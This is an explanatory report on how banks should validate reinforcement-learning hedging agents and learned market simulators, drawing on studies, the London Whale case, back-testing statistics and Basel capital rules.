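In 2026, the FDIC and the other agencies accepted interpretability measures or benchmarking as substitutes for a theoretical review, which was a sensible concession for a network with no stated theory. But a stated theory can help validators predict when a model will fail in a way that these substitutes do not. Black-Scholes is wrong about volatility, but its assumptions are explicit, so a validator can predict that a hedge based on it will suffer when volatility jumps. Benchmarking shows which of two models fits the known data better but gives little warning about conditions outside those data.

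A validator can use interpretability measures to examine what a network has learned. One of the training methods that Merchant and colleagues tested matches different views of the same share. The resulting network grouped its data closely by firm and hardly at all by day, although the researchers consider the day-level structure arguably more important. A validator would therefore have good reason to doubt that a simulator built on that network would be reliable in a market-wide fall, but could not tell from this finding which trades an agent would learn in the simulator.

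The two substitutes may be enough for a simulator that only supplies routine risk reports, because the bank can soon compare its estimates with what happened, but they are not enough for one that trains agents. Developers of a training simulator should list the properties the simulated market must have, such as no riskless profit, no drift beyond trading costs, volatility that persists after a crash and a realistic response to orders. Each property comes from financial theory or long observation, and validators can test for it without understanding the network's weights. These tests, along with the rank test, would give a validator a better basis for approving the simulator than a theoretical review alone.

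## How should the agent itself be tested before use, and by whom?

A learned market simulator can pass all of these tests and still produce a bad agent, because mistakes can also enter through the agent's training objective, the training run, and the code that turns the network's output into orders.

An objective can reward something the desk does not want. Fathi and Hientzsch score their agents each day by

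cost = −profit + (*λ*/2) × profit²

where a lower cost is better. This is a common shortcut for balancing average profit against variance, but the square penalises large gains as well as losses. If *λ* is 0.1, a gain of 30 costs the same as a loss of 10. The daily profit also depends on the value at which the bank's books carry the option. If that value comes from a poor pricing model, the agent learns to keep the books steady, which is not quite the same as covering what the desk will owe its client.

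Training starts from random weights and can end at a poor strategy even if the objective is right. The execution code can also carry out a good strategy incorrectly. For example, an E-mini future covers 50 units of the S&P 500, so a desk that needs 5,100 units should buy 102 contracts, but a program that leaves out the conversion will order 5,100 contracts.

### A market with a known answer

The easiest test is to train the agent, with its usual code and settings, in a Black-Scholes market without drift or trading costs, where theory gives the right hedge and its expected error. For an option with its strike at the current price, the error of a delta hedge has a standard deviation of roughly 0.89 times the option's price, divided by the square root of the number of trades. For the 101-point call in the running example, hedged on 21 trading days, that is about 20 points. An agent with a much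 larger error has not learned to hedge. A much smaller error probably means the code is leaking future prices to the agent, because nobody can do much better in this market without knowing them.

The Wells Fargo study ran a test of this kind. Fathi and Hientzsch simulated a share priced at 100 with 20% volatility and trained two agents to hedge a 30-day call on it. Both agents received the time, the share price, the option price, its delta and their own holding. One used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), in which one network proposes trades and another estimates their long-run cost. The other, the path-trained agent, learned from whole paths, as in deep hedging, but with a daily score and a separate small network for each day. They then ran both agents on 1,000 new paths and varied the conditions.

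| Condition | DDPG agent | Path-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| No trading costs | Close to the delta hedge | Close to the delta hedge |
| Rising trading costs | Better than the delta hedge | Better than the delta hedge |
| No costs, delta removed from the inputs | Worse than the path-trained agent | At least as good as the delta hedge |
| Longer-dated option | No comparable decline reported | Noticeably worse |
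| Higher volatility | Widest spread of results; the most common result becomes a gain | Wider spread; the most common result stays near zero |
| Different discount factors in training | Noticeable changes in results | Little change |

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Fathi and Hientzsch tried values from 0.95 to 0.999. At 0.95, a result 29 days away counts for 23% of its size, so a developer who picks the value casually can change how much the outcome at expiry influences the agent.

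Both agents passed the basic test, but the study is weak evidence about which method is better because the DDPG agent trained on only 5,000 paths, while the other trained for 100 rounds with 50,000 new paths in each. Trading cost about 1% of the amount traded, 100 times what Colombi and colleagues assumed for the S&P 500 index. The agents' advantage over the delta hedge would be smaller if trading cost less.

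Fathi and Hientzsch attribute the DDPG agent's frequent gains at high volatility to profits on share trades that outweighed the costs. The simulated share had a drift of 5% a year, so the agent may have learned to bet on the drift. Or it may have hedged loosely, which gives an option seller gains in most months and heavy losses in a few. To check, a validator could remove that drift and then compare the worst 1% of results. This would take far more than 1,000 paths, since the worst 1% of 1,000 is only ten results.

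### A strong classical rival

A plain delta hedge is easy to beat. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) describes a test by Ruf and Wang of a rule that holds 0.9 times the Black-Scholes delta for calls and 1.1 times for puts. With daily trading, the rule beat 14 of 16 models, including every neural network trained on past prices. With trades every two days, it beat all 16. The test covered single periods without trading costs, which removes the main advantage of a deep hedging agent, but it shows that simply rescaling the delta can capture much of an apparent improvement.

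When trading is costly, a delta hedge with a band is a fairer benchmark. It trades only when the holding is more than a set distance from delta. Fathi and Hientzsch's DDPG agent seems to have learned something similar. Halfway through the option's life, its daily trades had a standard deviation of 9.4 shares per 100-share option, compared with 12.4 for the delta hedge. A validator should therefore tune the band on the agent's own training paths and measure how much of the agent's advantage remains. If none remains, the bank should use the band, because its staff can explain it. Cohen and colleagues make the same argument for simple benchmarks in general.

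Developers often choose benchmarks that are easier to beat. Lucius and colleagues compared their agent with holding an index fund, doing nothing, and following simple rules based on momentum or volatility. They report that delta hedges did worse, but leave them out of the main tables. They otherwise tested carefully. They doubled the trading costs, calculated confidence intervals, and conceded that the agent's interval overlapped the index fund's. They also published their code so another team could repeat the work.

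A validator with that code would still have questions about the test and the data. The researchers tried 12 combinations of trading frequency and slippage (the extra cost of executing a trade) and chose one partly for its results in the test period, so those results no longer count as a clean test. The chosen combination also used the lowest of the four slippage assumptions, although the market determines slippage, not the developer. The data reportedly cover 18,018 trading days since 2005, but US exchanges were open on only about 4,800 days from 2005 to 2023. If the extra rows are repeats, the results are less certain than they look.

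### Small changes, repeated training and unfamiliar markets

Sensitivity tests show whether the agent's trades change smoothly as the market moves. With the index at 5,000, a 10-point rise should add about 0.016 to the delta of the one-month call. An agent that faces trading costs may reasonably ignore such a small move, but if its holding jumps by 0.2, something is wrong. The validator should normally move the index and the option prices together, because changing one alone creates a market that could not exist.

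Testing the agent on impossible inputs is still useful because it shows how the agent handles bad data. Lucius and colleagues' program replaces missing values with zeros. If it does this after rescaling the inputs so that zero means average, a missing volatility quote gives the network the same input as a calm, ordinary day, even in a crash, when quotes are most likely to go missing.

Retraining an agent from several random starts shows how much its behavior depends on luck. Fathi and Hientzsch did this with both of their agents and found that the scores settled down reasonably well each time. A validator should also compare the retrained agents' trades, since agents with the same average score can hold very different positions after a 20% fall. If ten retrained agents agree in calm markets but disagree after such a fall, the training paths probably contained too few similar falls.

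The best of ten runs will also look better than it is. If all ten agents are equally good and chance alone gives their measured losses a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest loss will be about 8 points below the average. Retesting the chosen agent on a fresh set of paths removes this advantage, as long as nobody uses the new results to choose again.

Next, the validator runs the agent in simulators it has never trained in, such as a Heston model or a learned simulator fitted to another decade. A poor result does not prove that the agent is bad, because the other simulator may be the wrong one. Changing one property at a time is more informative. If the agent's losses double when simulated volatility takes three months to subside after a crash instead of one, the bank knows it is relying on the assumption that volatility subsides quickly.

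### A deliberate search for failure

Random testing mostly finds common faults. If an agent fails badly on one path in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random paths has a 90% chance of missing the failure. Fathi and Hientzsch recommend an adversarial search for rare failures, though they leave it for later work.

Validators can test a deep hedging agent with existing tools. The calculation that adjusts the network's weights in training can also be used to measure how the result changes with each day's simulated return. A validator can start from an ordinary path and gradually shift the returns towards a larger loss. The shifts have to be plausible as a whole, because small daily changes add up. Shifting each day's return by 0.1 percentage points in the same direction for 21 days moves an index at 5,000 by about 105 points.

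In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) tested hedging agents with adversarial changes to the whole distribution of paths instead of to one path at a time. Small shifts made standard deep hedging strategies perform much worse, and agents trained against such shifts performed better on new data. The first finding matters more to a validator, because an agent can perform very well on new paths from its own simulator and still be vulnerable to small shifts in the distribution.

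Failures can be too rare for the search to get started. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues solved this for simulated driving and walking in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) by studying weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often and in related ways. Their method found failures far faster than random testing did. A bank could do the same with copies of its hedging agent saved during training.

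Every hedge loses money on some paths, so when the agent loses money, the validator needs to run a textbook delta-vega hedge on the same path. If the agent loses 400 points and the textbook hedge loses 380, the loss came from a bad market. If the textbook hedge loses only 60, the agent has a fault that somebody should explain before it trades.

### Explaining the agent's trades

Fathi and Hientzsch also used SHAP values, which divide a network's output among its inputs according to each one's average contribution. Without trading costs, the DDPG agent relied most on delta. With high costs, its current holding became the second most important input, which is consistent with avoiding unnecessary trades. This check is useful because an agent that did not use its current holding could not be controlling its costs.

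The method is less reliable when inputs carry nearly the same information, as the share price, the option price and delta do. After the researchers removed delta, the path-trained agent relied most on the option price when trading was free and on the share price when it was not. It is hard to tell whether the agent's strategy really changed or the agent just switched between near-duplicate inputs. Averages over ordinary days are also a poor guide to what the agent will do in a crash.

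Familiar inputs do not make the rule that combines them easy to understand. Lucius and colleagues argue that their agent is easy to audit because its inputs are familiar quantities such as volatility and interest rates, but it takes in eight of them over a 30-day window, or 240 numbers at a time.

Fathi and Hientzsch warn that different explanation methods can contradict one another. They advise validators to check the training as well, test the agent under ordinary and stressed conditions, find out where its performance deteriorates, and add monitoring and safeguards for those conditions. This advice is sound because a plausible explanation may help a validator decide where to look for failures, but it does not replace the search.

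### Incentives, competence and influence

Under the supervisors' 2011 guidance (FDIC copy), effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Meeting each of these conditions for a hedging agent takes practical effort.

Validators have better incentives when their pay does not depend on the desk's profits. The supervisors suggested tying their pay to the quality of the validation work. This may be difficult here, because few people understand both options and neural networks, and those who do can probably earn more by building agents than by testing them.

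Even competent validators can do little without access. They need the agent's weights to run an adversarial search and the simulator to retrain the agent. They also need complete training logs, including abandoned runs, to tell whether the developers picked the best of three agents or the best of 300. Retraining also requires computing power. Fathi and Hientzsch used a computer with eight cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, so repeating their work ten times would take few resources. A simulator as large as J.P. Morgan's TradeFM, which has 524 million parameters, would need much more, and a validation team without its own computing budget would have to accept the developers' account.

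Influence means that someone can refuse approval without being overruled. In 2011 the supervisors proposed a good test of this, which is to look for a record of cases in which validation changed a model or its use. If a validation team has approved 40 agents in a row, the developers may be excellent, but more likely the team lacks the power to refuse.

In 2026, the FDIC and the other agencies emphasised rigour over organisational structure, which is reasonable but incomplete. A colleague from another desk who retrains the agent and tries to make it fail adds much more than a separate department that only reads the developers' report. But that colleague also has to be willing to annoy the developers, and a separate reporting line makes this easier.

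### Independent people, shared data

A fully independent validation team can still repeat the developers' mistake. If both teams fit their simulators to data from the same decade, their agents will probably make the same bet and appear to confirm each other. The 2011 text's warning that a close match with a benchmark can create a "false degree of comfort" applies here.

The validators should therefore build at least one test market, even a crude one, without the developers' simulator or main data. A Heston model fitted to 1998–2009 data, or a program that reshuffles blocks of old returns, may be less realistic overall than the learned simulator, but it will have different errors. An agent that does well in both markets is less likely to be exploiting the errors in either.

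This kind of independence is limited because the S&P 500 has only one history. Data from older decades and other countries helps, but the more different the market, the more easily the developers can dismiss a bad result as irrelevant.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio whose risk it had just started measuring with a new model, even though it had a separate model review group, written policies and a supervisor's guidance. The main official accounts are a January 2013 report by the bank's task force and a March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

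The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Its traders in London, including Bruno Iksil, who became known as the London Whale, had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when companies default. In January 2012 the positions pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit four days in a row, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study. On 30 January the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, and its reported risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report. This ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by late March, according to the same report.

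The developer of the new model had never built a value-at-risk model before, and had asked for help but not received enough. Staff ran the calculation on spreadsheets, copying data from one to the next by hand. The model review group noticed operational problems and did only limited back-testing, but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. CFO magazine reported that the office never did. The task force found some evidence that pressure to finish had made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws.

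Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) recounts that one spreadsheet also contained a formula error that lowered value-at-risk. According to the task force, the formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a credit spread rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet returned 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error probably halved the measured volatility wherever it applied, though the task force could not establish how much of the overall fall in value-at-risk it explained.

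In May 2012, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Senate report put the eventual loss at at least $6.2 billion, and in 2013 American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million.

The model removed a warning when the bank needed one, though it did not cause the trades, and the traders also ignored several other limits. The Federal Reserve dates the supervisors' guidance to 4 April 2011, nearly ten months before the switch. The guidance's warnings about spreadsheets and deficient models both applied here, but the reviewers approved the model on the basis of a promise.

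A reviewer could have caught the formula error in minutes by feeding the spreadsheet a series of rates with a known volatility and checking the result. The case supports the agencies' 2026 view that a separate review group is no substitute for a rigorous review. It also shows why independence matters. CFO reported that the task force found some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

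### Do banks bias their own risk models?

Several studies have found a pattern that extends beyond the London Whale. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, examined how often banks' trading losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk. Such losses became more frequent in the quarter after a bank's equity fell, as one would expect if banks short of capital were underreporting risk to lower their capital requirements.

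A simpler explanation is that turbulent markets both reduce a bank's equity and cause losses larger than an honest model predicts. To address this, the researchers used a feature of the capital rules under which the incentive to underreport risk rises or falls abruptly depending on how many such losses a bank has already had. Reported risk changed in line with that incentive, which is hard to explain by turbulence alone.

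*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compares different banks' estimates of the chance of default on loans they make jointly. The estimates should be similar because the borrower is the same, but banks with less capital gave lower ones. Their estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that they contained less information than the other banks' estimates, rather than extra knowledge about the borrower.

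By contrast, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, found that the six largest Canadian banks overstated their risk. Over 7,354 trading days, losses exceeded value-at-risk on only two, when about 74 were expected. The researchers attribute this mainly to caution and to banks' underestimating how far their risks offset one another. Their data come from before the financial crisis, when the banks had less reason to economise on capital. The findings are therefore compatible with the earlier evidence, since banks do not always understate risk but seem more likely to when they gain from it.

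None of these studies covers hedging agents, and a desk's incentives differ from those of a bank short of capital. But a desk that wants its agent approved makes many more choices than the developer of a value-at-risk model, including the simulator, the risk measure, the assumed costs, the random start and the test period. It can make each choice in good faith and still end up with the combination that makes the agent look best. The most useful safeguard is probably for the validators to set the test period, the costs and the benchmark hedge before the developers see any results.

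## What can realised profits and losses prove, and how soon?

Once an agent is trading, each day adds a result that its developers could not have picked in advance. Outcomes analysis of these results is the strongest evidence a bank can get, but a year provides only about 250 of them. A few months can be enough to check how risky an agent is, while checking whether it is profitable can take several decades.

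### Counting exceptions

The best-known form of outcomes analysis is back-testing value-at-risk. A day when the loss exceeds value-at-risk is called an exception. At the 99% level, a correct model averages exceptions on 1% of days, or 2.5 in 250 trading days, but luck alone can produce none or six.

The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the odds of judging a model wrongly, assuming that exceptions are independent of one another.

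| Bank rejects the model at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a model with twice the proper exception rate | Chance of accepting one with three times the proper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more | Under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

The Committee uses three zones because any single cut-off has a serious weakness. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the cause could be a bad model or bad luck, and ten or more put it in the red zone.

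More data reduces both errors. Over 1,000 days, or about four years, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would reject about 8% of correct models and accept about 10% of models with twice the correct exception rate. A bank that cannot wait that long can also count less extreme losses. At the 95% level, a correct model has 12.5 exceptions a year on average, and after one year a cut-off of 19 would reject about 5% of correct models and accept about 8% of those with twice the correct rate. But a model that is accurate at the 95% level can still be wrong about the most extreme losses. In their 2011 guidance, supervisors recommended checking several percentiles.

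### Clusters, and the 2008 crisis

Clustered exceptions are a warning sign even if the total is as expected, and validators can test for them. Suppose a bank has ten exceptions in 1,000 days, exactly the expected number, but three of them come the day after another exception. Independent exceptions would cluster that much less than once in 10,000 samples.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, applied two tests for clustering of VaR exceptions to five large US banks. One checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. The other uses the number of days between exceptions, so it can also detect clusters in which the exceptions don't fall on consecutive days.

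From the early 2000s through the financial crisis, four of the five banks had an overall exception rate statistically indistinguishable from 1%. All five failed on clustering, because almost all of their exceptions came in the crisis. Before June 2007, the banks' value-at-risk was roughly twice as high as it needed to be. After that, exceptions occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. Years of excessive caution had offset a period of excessive risk, so the overall rate looked right. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that UBS, which had not had an exception since 1998, had 16 in the third quarter of 2007.

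The five banks' models adapted slowly because they used one to five years of market history, which was on average about a month out of date. O'Brien and Szerszen compared them with GARCH, a simple model in which tomorrow's expected volatility depends on today's volatility and the size of today's surprise. GARCH, fitted to each bank's daily profits, still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster. It could not replace the banks' models because it does not identify which positions are risky.

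*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that banks' value-at-risk was too high again after the crisis. A calm year without exceptions is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a crisis.

### March 2020

The crash of March 2020 shows how hard it can be to tell a bad model from an extraordinary market. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of that year, or 6.3 per bank, which puts the average bank in the amber zone after three months.

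The researchers, all at the Federal Reserve, then tested simpler models on an equal mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best, a GARCH model updated daily, had six exceptions in the same quarter. The worst, which used week-old data and settings from 2019, had 11. The researchers concluded that the market was the main cause of the exceptions. On 12 March, the VIX, an index of expected share volatility, rose by 24.9 points, compared with a 99th-percentile daily rise of 7.0 points in 2007–2009.

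Supervisors agreed and excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. Counting them would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion in the middle of a crash. One reason for doubt, Abboud and colleagues note, is that banks tend to set value-at-risk cautiously, which may have kept their number of exceptions down. The comparison also shows only that the banks' models were about as good as the alternatives, not that any of them was good enough for a crash.

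The exclusion was reasonable for capital requirements, but validators of a hedging agent should not copy it, because a crash is when the desk most needs the hedge to work. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that the 2020 rise in exceptions was followed by another when volatility returned after 2021.

### From value-at-risk to agents

A hedging agent outputs holdings rather than a loss forecast, so the bank has to produce a forecast to check against actual losses. Each afternoon, the bank can run the desk's options and the agent's chosen hedge through 10,000 simulated versions of the next day and record the loss exceeded in 100 of them. It then counts exceptions, the days when the actual loss exceeds the recorded one, as it would for value-at-risk. Too many exceptions mean that the simulator understates market moves or leaves out a risk in the position.

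In 2011 the supervisors wanted back-tests run at a frequency that matches the model's forecast horizon. For a one-month hedge that gives only 12 separate results a year, enough to estimate the standard deviation of the hedging error to within about 20%. There are more daily results, but they depend on the prices at which the desk values its options. A desk that uses stale option prices will report profits that are smoother than its actual profits.

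### Risk shows up sooner than profit

The two formulas below give the standard errors of an agent's measured risk and of its Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio is average yearly profit divided by the yearly standard deviation of profit. Here *σ* is the true standard deviation, *n* the number of results and *T* the number of years. Both formulas assume independent, normally distributed results, and the second is an approximation for modest Sharpe ratios.

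standard error of the standard deviation ≈ *σ*/√(2*n*)

standard error of the Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√*T*

With 250 daily results, the first formula gives about 4.5% of *σ*, so a bank can check an agent's day-to-day risk fairly precisely within a year. The second formula depends only on the number of years, for the same reason that more frequent prices don't help to estimate drift. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 needs one year to be two standard errors above zero, and a strategy with a ratio of 1 needs four. A ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years, and even then the measured ratio has only about an even chance of being high enough. By that time the bank will have retrained the agent many times.

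The agent that Lucius and colleagues trained had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 from 2020 to 2023. Over four years, that is one standard error above zero, yet they report a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. A likely explanation is that their test uses overlapping windows, which turn about 1,000 trading days into 7,529 steps. If these were separate days, they would cover 30 years, and a ratio of 0.50 would be 2.7 standard errors above zero. Their methods allow for dependence between neighbouring results but may not correct for the same day appearing many times.

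Hedging agents are easier to validate than trading agents because the main claim about them concerns risk. The desk can also compare the agent with a textbook hedge on the same days, which removes much of the market noise. It can see any savings on trading costs in its own records.

Risk measurements can expose a bet whose profitability would take decades to establish. The agent with the mistaken 5% drift held 0.625 more units of the index than it needed. At 20% volatility, the extra holding gains or loses about 39 points on a typical day, while a clean hedge of the same call is off by about 5 points. The validator would notice within a week or two that the agent was taking far too much risk.

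### Fat tails

The 4.5% figure is too optimistic for real trading results, which have fat tails. The usual measure of this is kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If *κ* is the kurtosis, the standard error becomes

*σ* × √((*κ* − 1)/(4*n*))

If daily results have a kurtosis of 10, a standard deviation estimated from one year of them has an error of about 9.5%, and reducing the error to 4.5% takes 4.5 years of results. With a kurtosis of 30, the error after one year is 17%. Volatile days also cluster, so 250 daily results contain less information than 250 independent ones would.

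A larger problem is that the estimate describes only the market that produced the data. In Colombi and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of a delta hedge's results was nearly six times as high in 2020 as in 2019, so a bank that had measured the 2019 figure perfectly could still have been unprepared for March 2020.

This especially affects option sellers, because their large losses are rare. An agent that stops buying protection against crashes will look cheaper and less risky until there is a crash. The worst 1% of trading days amounts to only two or three days a year, so realised results provide very little evidence about the losses that matter most. To assess those losses, the bank still depends on the stress tests it ran before approving the agent.

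### The best of many

The sixteen-year requirement applies to a strategy chosen in advance, but developers usually choose one after comparing many on past prices. Over five years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.45. The best of 1,000 independent worthless strategies will be about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45 and will look excellent to someone who sees only that strategy.

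Statisticians have published several corrections for multiple trials. The oldest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false positive by the number of trials. With a single trial, a five-year Sharpe ratio of 0.74 is enough to rule out luck at the 5% level, but after 1,000 trials the Bonferroni threshold is 1.74. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu (2015) used such corrections to calculate how far an investor should mark down a reported Sharpe ratio.

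David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) instead compares the winner with the result expected from the best strategy if all of them were worthless, and adjusts for skewed or fat-tailed returns. This test is stricter, and with normal returns the winner in this example would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 to reach 95% confidence.

Both thresholds are too high if the strategies closely resemble one another, because 1,000 variants of one idea may amount to only 20 independent trials. Halbert White's reality check (2000) accounts for this similarity by resampling all the strategies' returns together and recording how well the best one does each time. A later method, by Bailey, López de Prado and two colleagues, divides the history into blocks, picks the best strategy on half of them and checks how it ranks on the other half. It repeats this for every way of splitting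 the blocks in half. If the winner often ranks below the median on the other half, the selection process is mostly picking lucky strategies.

Selection also makes hedging agents look better than they are, though by less. If developers test 1,000 equally good agents on separate years of normally distributed results, the one with the best result will appear about 14% less risky than it is. The effect is usually smaller when the agents share a test year, because their results move together.

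All these corrections depend on an accurate count of the trials. Simulated training runs do not count as trials if the developers chose between them without looking at real results. But if they test a trained agent on past prices, dislike the result and change the simulator, that is another trial, even if nobody records it. Results from trading after the bank has fixed the agent's weights avoid this problem, unless the bank tracks 20 agents and reports only the best.

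### Where the money came from

A single profit figure combines causes that a validator would want to see separately. Most trading desks already divide each day's profit or loss by cause, using the sensitivities of their options. In the running example, the desk is short a single one-month call with the index at 5,000. The agent holds 0.61 units of the index, although the call's delta is 0.51. The index then falls by 50 points and implied volatility rises by two percentage points.

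| Cause | Calculation | Profit or loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Index holding beyond delta | 0.10 × (−50) | −5.0 |
| Change in delta as the index moves | −½ × 0.0016 × 50² | −2.0 |
| Higher implied volatility | −6 × 2 | −12.0 |
| One day less to expiry | | +2.4 |
| Trading costs | 0.2 units traded at 0.01% | −0.1 |
| Total explained | | −16.7 |

The explanation is nearly complete if the books show a loss of 17 points, but a loss of 30 would mean that something is missing, such as a wrong option price or an unintended order from the agent. The supervisors' 2011 guidance treats unexplained volatility in trading profits as a possible sign that a model measures hedging relationships badly.

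The first line of the table is the most useful for a learned agent. A hedging agent may have good reason to hold more or less than delta, for example to save costs, but over a year these differences should not be a major source of profit. If they are, the agent is betting on the direction of the market, and the desk should treat this as a fault even if the bet is profitable.

### The profit-and-loss attribution test

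The Basel Committee's capital standards include a related check on the risk model that a bank uses to calculate how much capital a trading desk needs. Under the *Internal models approach*, the bank calculates each desk's daily profit in three ways. Actual profit includes trades made during the day. Hypothetical profit is what the previous evening's positions would have earned if nobody had traded. Risk-theoretical profit is what the desk's risk model produces for those unchanged positions.

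The profit-and-loss attribution test compares the last two over 250 days, using Spearman's rank correlation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the distance is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the distance is above 0.12, the desk is in the red zone and has to use a standard formula instead of its own model. A risk model that ignored implied volatility would miss the largest loss in the table above, and a desk with many such days would probably fail the test.

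Each desk also has to pass a fairly lenient back-test. A desk fails only if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. Both limits are 4.8 times the number expected from a correct model.

The attribution test has the advantage over back-testing that it needs no forecast. It compares two figures for a day that has already happened, so an unexpected crash can't explain a mismatch. But good hedging makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the risk model's figure is off by a random 5 points a day. An unhedged call typically gains or loses 28 points a day, so the rank correlation is still about 0.98. After hedging, only about 5 points of daily movement remain, and the same error lowers the correlation to about 0.69, which is in the red zone. A bank that adapts this test to a hedging agent should therefore also report the size of the error in money.

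A similar comparison would work for a learned simulator that also prices options. The bank would enter each day's actual change in the index and volatility, use the simulator to revalue the desk's positions, and compare the result with hypothetical profit. This tests only the pricing, since the simulator doesn't have to predict the market's move.

The difference between actual and hypothetical profit matters for agents that trade during the day. Abboud and colleagues found that in March 2020 the largest banks lost money on positions held overnight but more than made it up through new trades. A test of hypothetical profit, which assumes unchanged positions, would have left out those gains. The Basel Committee has banks count exceptions under both measures and use the higher number, which is cautious but can penalise an agent that responds well to a crash.

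The attribution test isn't yet in force in the United States. In March 2026, US agencies proposed making a standard formula the default for trading risk. Under the proposal, only desks with prior approval could use internal models, and those desks would have to pass quarterly tests, including profit-and-loss attribution (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026). On 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026), and its board is scheduled to vote on 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

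A desk that failed could face a large cost. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the proposal would raise banks' risk-weighted assets for trading, which determine the capital requirement, by about 30% with current model approvals and about 89% if every desk used the standard formula. Losing all current approvals would therefore raise those assets by about 45%. ISDA represents derivatives dealers and wants the proposal changed, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Still, a binding capital rule gives banks a stronger reason to check their models than guidance they can ignore without criticism.

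### Running an agent without real trades

Before an agent trades, the bank can run it in parallel for a few months, giving it live data and recording the trades it proposes without sending any orders. This tests the data feeds and the code under real conditions, on prices that nobody could have used in development. If daily results were normally distributed, three months of them would be enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 9%.

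A parallel run doesn't test execution, because the bank has to assume the price of every trade. That assumption is reasonable for a few index futures but much weaker for options in a falling market, when dealers widen their spreads. Brief real trading in small amounts would give better evidence on costs, though not on the effect of large orders.

Parallel running is also a good way to compare an agent with its retrained replacement, because results from the same days share most of their noise. If the correlation between the two versions' results is *ρ*, the standard error of the percentage difference in their risk is about √((1 − *ρ*²)/*n*), where *n* is the number of trading days. With a correlation of 0.95, three months of parallel running give a standard error of about 4%, compared with nearly 13% for results from two unrelated periods of the same length.

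The 2011 guidance recommends a similar comparison, called parallel outcomes analysis. The FDIC and the other supervisors wrote that if the adjusted model does not outperform the original, it probably needs more changes before it replaces the original. For hedging agents, this rule can mislead. Suppose a bank retrains its agent to hold more protection after a crash. If calm months follow, the new version will look worse than the old one because its extra protection costs money and goes unused. The validator should therefore also compare both versions on past and simulated crashes.

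### Overrides

When a trader must approve each trade, every refusal or change is evidence about the agent. The bank should record the agent's proposal, the actual trade and the trader's reason, ideally before the result is known. It also needs to run a copy of the agent as if nobody had intervened, because each day's proposal depends on the holdings left from the day before. Without that copy, the bank cannot work out how much the trader's intervention gained or lost over the life of the option.

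If traders override the agent 40 times in a year, they might improve the result 26 times. If each override were equally likely to help or hurt, they would do at least that well only about 4% of the time, which suggests that the traders know something the agent does not. But the size of the gains and losses matters too. A trader who keeps refusing to buy crash protection will be right most of the time, but one crash can cost more than all the earlier refusals saved.

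A low override rate may mean that the agent is good or that the trader has stopped checking its proposals. A bank can test whether the trader is still checking by occasionally inserting an obviously bad proposal, with a block that keeps it from reaching the market, and seeing whether the trader rejects it.

### Early warnings

Some measures react faster than profit. In 2011, the supervisors recommended that banks back-test models with long horizons and also use early-warning measures from shortly after a model's introduction. In the 2026 revision, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies name back-testing and outlier analysis as possible forms of outcomes analysis, but no longer mention early-warning measures, parallel outcomes analysis or overrides.

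Lucius and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent's recent Sharpe ratio, how much it trades, its actual trading costs, and how far its holdings drift from a benchmark hedge. The Sharpe ratio is the least useful of these because its standard error over three months is 2, so a worthless agent can easily show a higher ratio than an excellent one. Trading costs are much more informative. If the developers assumed 0.01% and the desk has paid 0.03% on each of its first 20 trades, the desk can tell without waiting for profit figures that the agent is trading too often for its market.

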